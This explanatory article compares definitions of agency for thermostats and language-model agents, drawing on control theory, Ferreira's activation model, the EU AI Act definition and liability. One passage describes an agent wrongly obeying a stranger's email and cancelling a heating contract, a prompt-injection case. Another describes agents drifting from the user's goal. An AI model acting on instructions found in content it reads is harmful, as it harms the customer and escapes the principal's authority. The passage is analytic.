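| Observation | The log shows that the heating starts at 7:00 and takes over an hour to warm the room, and the harness adds this to the context | Harness |
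| Next call | The model's output asks for a start at 5:45, and the harness asks the owner for approval | Harness and owner |
| Stop | The model's output is a message to the owner with no further tool request, so the harness ends the run | Model's output, unless the owner or a step limit ends the run first |

The model does nothing between calls, so it can't start a run or detect that a morning has passed. Its output still determines whether another call follows, because the harness keeps calling the model as long as the output requests tools. If Smithers's requirement to initiate and sustain an interaction applies to the model alone, the model fails both parts. The model and harness together sustain the run, but the owner initiates it.

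The request serves as the set point. A thermostat always subtracts the temperature from its set point, whereas the model has to interpret what "fix it" means at each call. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. The model may repeat an earlier plan without taking a tool's result into account, so the system behaves as an open loop even though it receives feedback. In a long run, the original request may also become so small a part of the context that the agent drifts towards another goal. Harnesses can reduce both problems by requiring the model to acknowledge each result before it plans the next action, and by repeating the original request periodically.

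### Waiting for a prompt, waking on a timer, staying on

A chatbot can sometimes run without a new message from the user. In June 2026, OpenAI expanded scheduled tasks in its chatbot ChatGPT (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*). A timer starts each run, at most once an hour. A task can check websites or connected apps for changes, use information from earlier runs, notify the user only when there is something to report, and stop once a given condition is met. Other software cannot start a run by sending a signal when something happens.

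OpenAI and Anthropic then launched agents that they describe as always on. OpenAI's Dots, released in September 2026, run on their own cloud computers and pursue a user's goals across several apps, according to Reuters' *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. For example, they can update a sales proposal when the customer's needs change. Users can set rules for when Dots must ask permission, and Dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. Anthropic's Claude Duet followed in October. It monitors a user's apps and raises matters that need attention unprompted, according to Rooprai's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

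An agent can be "always on" even if its model runs only at intervals. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Duet sends a briefing every morning and can check the user's accounts every few hours, so it may check its surroundings less often than a scheduled task that runs hourly. As with a battery-powered thermostat that sleeps between readings, the length of the gap matters only relative to how quickly things change.

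The more important difference is how much is left to decide when the system starts running. The user of a scheduled task has usually specified what to look for, whereas Duet has to work out which of the day's emails and calendar entries justify interrupting the user. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misjudge urgency. The user still sets Duet up, as a person installs a thermostat, and can limit what it does. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Duet asks before it sends messages or makes payments, and only the user can mark a task as complete.

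### Agency as permission to change the controller

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, leave aside what starts a system and look at what it may change while it runs. They begin with an ordinary plant and controller:

dx/dt = f(x, u, w)

u = π_α(I; θ, ζ)

Here x is the plant's state, u the command and w the disturbances. The information I consists of measurements, the controller's memory, results from tools, and messages from people or other agents, any of which may arrive late. Four variables determine how the controller turns this information into a command:

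- θ, its parameters, such as the gain of a heater control
- α, which of several control strategies is in use
- c, the workflow, or how parts such as a planner and a state estimator are connected
- ζ, the goal

Eslami and Yu say a system has autonomy if it generates commands without outside intervention while these variables stay fixed, and agency if it can change at least one of them during operation. A thermostat is therefore autonomous but has no agency. Smithers used "autonomy" to mean making one's own law, which is closer to what Eslami and Yu call agency, so two writers could agree on how a thermostat works but disagree about whether to call it autonomous.

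They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the abilities of the levels below it. The last column applies them to the heated room.

| Level | What the system can change while running | Type of system in control theory | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed | A thermostat follows the same rule all winter |
| 2 | Parameters and memory | Time-varying | The controller lowers its gain after builders insulate the room |
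| 3 | Strategy or tool, from a given list | Switched | It changes to a planner with a weather forecast when it expects a large error |
| 4 | Workflow | Hybrid, with both gradual changes and jumps | It adds an estimator of the temperature when the sensor becomes unreliable |
| 5 | Goals and designs | Hybrid, with changing goals | It decides that 12 °C is enough while the house is empty |

This definition keeps the plant-controller framework and treats an agent as a controller that is allowed to change parts of itself. Adaptive control is at Level 2, so engineers were building machines with a little agency long before language models. The same language model could be at Level 3 in a harness that lets it choose among three heating programs, and at Level 5 in one that lets it decide how warm the room should be.

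The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is not entirely clear. Integral control keeps a running total, which is a kind of memory, and Level 2 includes memory. But Eslami and Yu also state that memory is not one of the variables that determine agency, which would leave an ordinary industrial controller at Level 1.

### Why changes that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Switching between two controller settings can make a plant unstable even if each setting alone would eventually bring the plant to its target. A stable setting may first move the plant further from the target before bringing it back. If the controller always switches before the plant starts to return, the plant keeps moving away.

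Eslami and Yu describe this with a measure V of the distance from the target. Under either setting, V shrinks at a rate of at least γ, but each switch may multiply it by up to ν, because the two settings call for different measures of distance. If the switches are τ seconds apart on average, one interval and one switch together multiply V by at most

ν e^(−γτ)

This is less than one if τ is greater than (ln ν)/γ, so the controller has to stay with each setting for a minimum time on average. Adaptation and delay slow the shrinking, which makes that minimum longer. For a controller that adapts, switches and responds late, the condition is

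γ > Lρ + βd + (ln ν)/τ

Here ρ is the speed of adaptation, d is the total delay, and L and β express how sensitive the system is to each. Changes in workflow and goal add similar terms. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget because every ability uses up part of the same γ.

They tested it on a simulated plant with two stable settings and estimated γ = 0.609 per second, ν = 2.2, L = 0.8 and β = 2.5. With switching alone, the formula requires an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches. In the simulation, the plant became unstable at about 1.2 seconds according to the text of the paper, or 1.35 according to a caption, so the prediction was close either way. Longer delays raised the limit, as expected. They then combined all three:

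| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adaptation, ρ | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Time between switches, τ | 4.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Delay, d | 0.03 s | 0.20 s |
| Used by adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Used by delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Used by switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left of 0.609 | +0.217 | −4.662 |
| Result | Settles at the target | Moves ever further away |

In another simulation, the controller switched between using the plant's state directly and using an estimate of it. The system was stable with either arrangement alone, but unstable when the controller switched between them frequently.

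The second case in the table is a poor illustration of abilities that are safe alone and unsafe together, because adaptation alone and switching alone each exceed the budget. A better example is a milder combination with ρ = 0.4, d = 0.1 s and τ = 2.5 s, where adaptation uses 0.32, delay 0.25 and switching about 0.32. Each is well within the budget of 0.609, but together they come to almost 0.89. This system could still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Eslami and Yu acknowledge. Exceeding the budget only means that the guarantee no longer applies.

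The version of the theorem that also covers changing goals needs a correction. Its distance V includes the parameters and goals, but one assumption requires V to keep shrinking while they are held fixed, which is impossible unless they are all zero. The same proof works if V covers only the plant and the controller's memory.

Eslami and Yu recommend preventing rapid switching with hysteresis, which means using two separate thresholds, as an on-off thermostat already does. According to their formula, the time between switches is at least the distance between the thresholds divided by the fastest rate of change. For the on-off thermostat in the heated room, that minimum is about eight minutes when it is 0 °C outside.

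### Judging whether to act at all

A system with the authority to change a controller must still decide when to use that authority. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem, which involves deciding whether a situation calls for a response, when, and in what form. In Ferreira's example, a personal agent notices a critical warning at its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. It should probably raise the warning first and summarise the messages later. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, the order should change.

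In Ferreira's model, each of an agent's commitments has a readiness λ, which depends on the situation, and the agent considers acting on a commitment only if

λ > ϑ

The threshold ϑ falls in an emergency and rises when an interruption would be disruptive or the agent is unsure. Once a commitment has passed the threshold, the agent may act, ask, wait or deliberately stay silent.

Behaviour is proactive if nobody ordered it and the agent's readiness exceeded the threshold. When a thermostat turns on the heater at night, nobody has just ordered it to, but the manufacturer and the user decided in advance whether, when and how it would respond. Ferreira calls such behaviour triggered, meaning neither commanded nor proactive.

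An action is triggered if a timer causes it directly, but it may be proactive if the timer only wakes the system to judge the situation. Duet's morning briefing seems to be triggered, while a message about an unpaid invoice could be proactive if the system had weighed the invoice against everything else that day. A notification from a scheduled task could also be proactive, so the labels "scheduled" and "always on" do not determine whether an action is triggered or proactive.

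The trigger also doesn't settle whether a system is an agent. Ferreira requires five elements, at least in part: lasting commitments, perception of the situation, appraisal of how much things matter, selection among permitted behaviours, and feedback that leads to revision. An appraisal has to draw on something the system keeps beyond its current input, such as a memory or a prediction of an action's effects. It also has to weigh how much the situation matters, not just apply a fixed rule. The percentages in the table show how completely each system has these five elements and four others, which concern activation and record-keeping.

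| System | What triggers it | Score | Ferreira's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Crossing the set point | 22% | Not an agent |
| Scheduled automation rule | Schedule or fixed condition | 22% | Not an agent |
| Chatbot without memory | Each prompt | 33% | Not an agent |
| Chat assistant with memory and tools | Prompt, then tool results | 39% | Agent |
| Coding agent | Task, then tool results | 56% | Agent |
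| Program that learns a game by playing against itself | State of the game and expected reward | 50% | Agent |

The thermostat fails because it only compares a reading with a threshold. The scheduled rule fails for the same reason and also lacks feedback. The two chat programs differ only in appraisal, which the second partly has because of its memory and its predictions about its tools. These scores are Ferreira's own judgements, and the paper reports no experiments.

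The appraisal requirement excludes thermostats, but other controllers may meet it. For example, a heating controller might predict the bill and discomfort from several possible schedules and choose the best one within fixed limits. It uses a stored model of the house and weighs outcomes by degree, as Ferreira requires. If it also corrects its model when a prediction is wrong, it seems to have all five elements, although engineers would regard it as ordinary predictive control.

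### Keeping full agency for living things

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves. They call these systems "agential" and believe that only organisms currently qualify. They call systems that appear to pursue goals, such as language-model agents, "agentic", and tools that follow direct instructions or a fixed algorithm non-agentic.

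In their view, the agentic label describes only a system's outward appearance. A language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and saying that it "plans" or "believes" adds nothing to a description of that process. They worry that researchers who use such words will imitate human minds when other designs might work better.

They argue in part that language-model systems have no goals or long-term plans independent of their prompts. The always-on agents of 2026 weaken this argument somewhat, since Duet, for example, can raise a matter its user never mentioned. But they don't affect the argument from self-production, because Duet doesn't produce or repair the computer it runs on. It also serves goals that come from its user and developer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes this kind of agency as autonomy in means rather than ends.

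The three categories are less useful for comparing machines. A chat assistant that drafts one email and an agent that manages a project for a month both count as agentic if they seem agentic to an observer. The classification also depends on who the observer is, since an engineer who knows the harness well may see a tool where a customer sees an assistant.

### Which systems count, and for whom

| System | Eslami and Yu | Ferreira | Gardner and Baulin | EU definition of an AI system |
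|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | Level 1, no agency | Not an agent | Non-agentic | Outside |
| Self-tuning thermostat | Level 2 | Probably not an agent | Non-agentic | Unclear |
| Predictive heating controller with a fixed model | Level 1, no agency | Borderline | Non-agentic | Unclear |
| Language-model coding agent | Level 3 or higher | Agent | Agentic | Inside |
| Claude Duet | Level 3 or higher | Agent, partly proactive | Agentic | Inside |

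The second and third rows show that Eslami and Yu's scale and Ferreira's test measure different things. The self-tuning thermostat ranks higher on Eslami and Yu's scale because it changes its own parameters, while the predictive controller comes closer to Ferreira's minimum because it weighs consequences. Neither ranking is mistaken, because an engineer who has to prove that a plant is stable needs to know what can change, while someone designing an assistant needs to know how it decides when to interrupt.

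The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to "AI systems", a broader category than agents. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains what the term covers. The European Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and issued the final text in July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

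They set a low standard for autonomy. A system needs only some independence from human involvement, and it can have this even if a person supplies every input, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. A chatbot that waits for each prompt therefore qualifies, and on a plain reading so does a thermostat. A system also doesn't have to adapt after release, so a trained network that no longer learns still counts.

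The decisive requirement is that the system infers how to generate its outputs, for example by learning from data or reasoning from stored knowledge. The guidelines exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A thermostat falls outside the definition because its rule comes entirely from its designer. A thermostat with a bimetal strip also fails an earlier requirement, that an AI system be computational.

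Systems in the middle of the range are harder to classify. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI, even though doctors supplied their knowledge, because these systems draw conclusions from it. The guidelines also list optimisation among AI techniques, but exclude some systems that only speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) lists basic data processing tools among the exclusions too. The predictive heating controller could be classified either way. In a commentary in Conventus Law's *EU*, the law firm Linklaters criticises this grey area but doubts that it matters much in practice, because the Act's main duties apply to prohibited, high-risk and general-purpose AI, where sophisticated systems will often clearly qualify as AI.

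### Who answers for what the system starts

In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) present this meaning alongside the computer science meaning, a system that senses, acts and achieves goals. The legal and economic meaning is almost the reverse of Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent act by a norm of its own, because an estate agent is an agent by virtue of pursuing the client's goal.

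Ferreira builds on the legal meaning. A mandate is a record of what a principal has authorised a system to do, and the principal can revoke it. Even a thermostat's 20 °C setting is a minimal mandate. While a mandate is in force, the principal is responsible for the system's behaviour. If there is none, the system's current owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, is responsible. The principal and the owner may be different parties, as when a company operates an agent for a customer.

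Suppose an agent like Duet cancels a heating contract because a stranger told it to by email. In Ferreira's theory, a stranger's email is evidence about the situation and never a command, however it is worded. The customer authorised the agent to manage the household's bills, perhaps including contracts, and the company operates the system that wrongly treated the email as a command. The theory identifies both relationships but doesn't determine how a court should divide the loss.

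Calling a system an agent doesn't have to shift blame away from people. Gardner and Baulin's stricter definition would avoid suggesting that the software is responsible, but Ferreira's theory calls the software an agent and still assigns responsibility to the principal or the owner. Similarly, Benthall and Clark argue that dividing a program into several "agents" resembles splitting it into subroutines and does not by itself create any difference in responsibility.

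### Which guarantees still hold

The proofs engineers rely on usually assume that certain things stay fixed or change slowly enough, so they are easiest to apply at Eslami and Yu's Level 1. At higher levels, the stability budget can replace these proofs only if someone can quantify how fast the system adapts, how often it switches and how long it takes. Eslami and Yu concede that these may be hard to quantify for a language model. They also assume that every message has a clear meaning. If several agents share the work, one may control the switching and another the adaptation, so neither can check the whole budget alone.

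Speed is often the first obstacle. In the simulated plant, a total delay of 0.24 seconds would use up the entire budget even without switching or adaptation, and a call to a large language model can easily take longer. The heated room changes over hours, so a delay of a few seconds makes no difference. For a faster plant, engineers have good reason to leave the inner loop to a fixed controller and let the language model adjust only its set point.

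Some limits do not depend on understanding the model. A harness can restrict changes to the heating strategy to one an hour, whatever the model outputs, which caps how much of the budget switching can use. Ferreira similarly requires the strictest limits on an agent's actions to sit outside the part of the system that learns.

No such limit on speed can prevent an agent with authority over goals from choosing the wrong goal. If an agent lowers the set point to 12 °C because it wrongly concludes that the house is empty, a controller with integral action will hold the room at exactly 12 °C.
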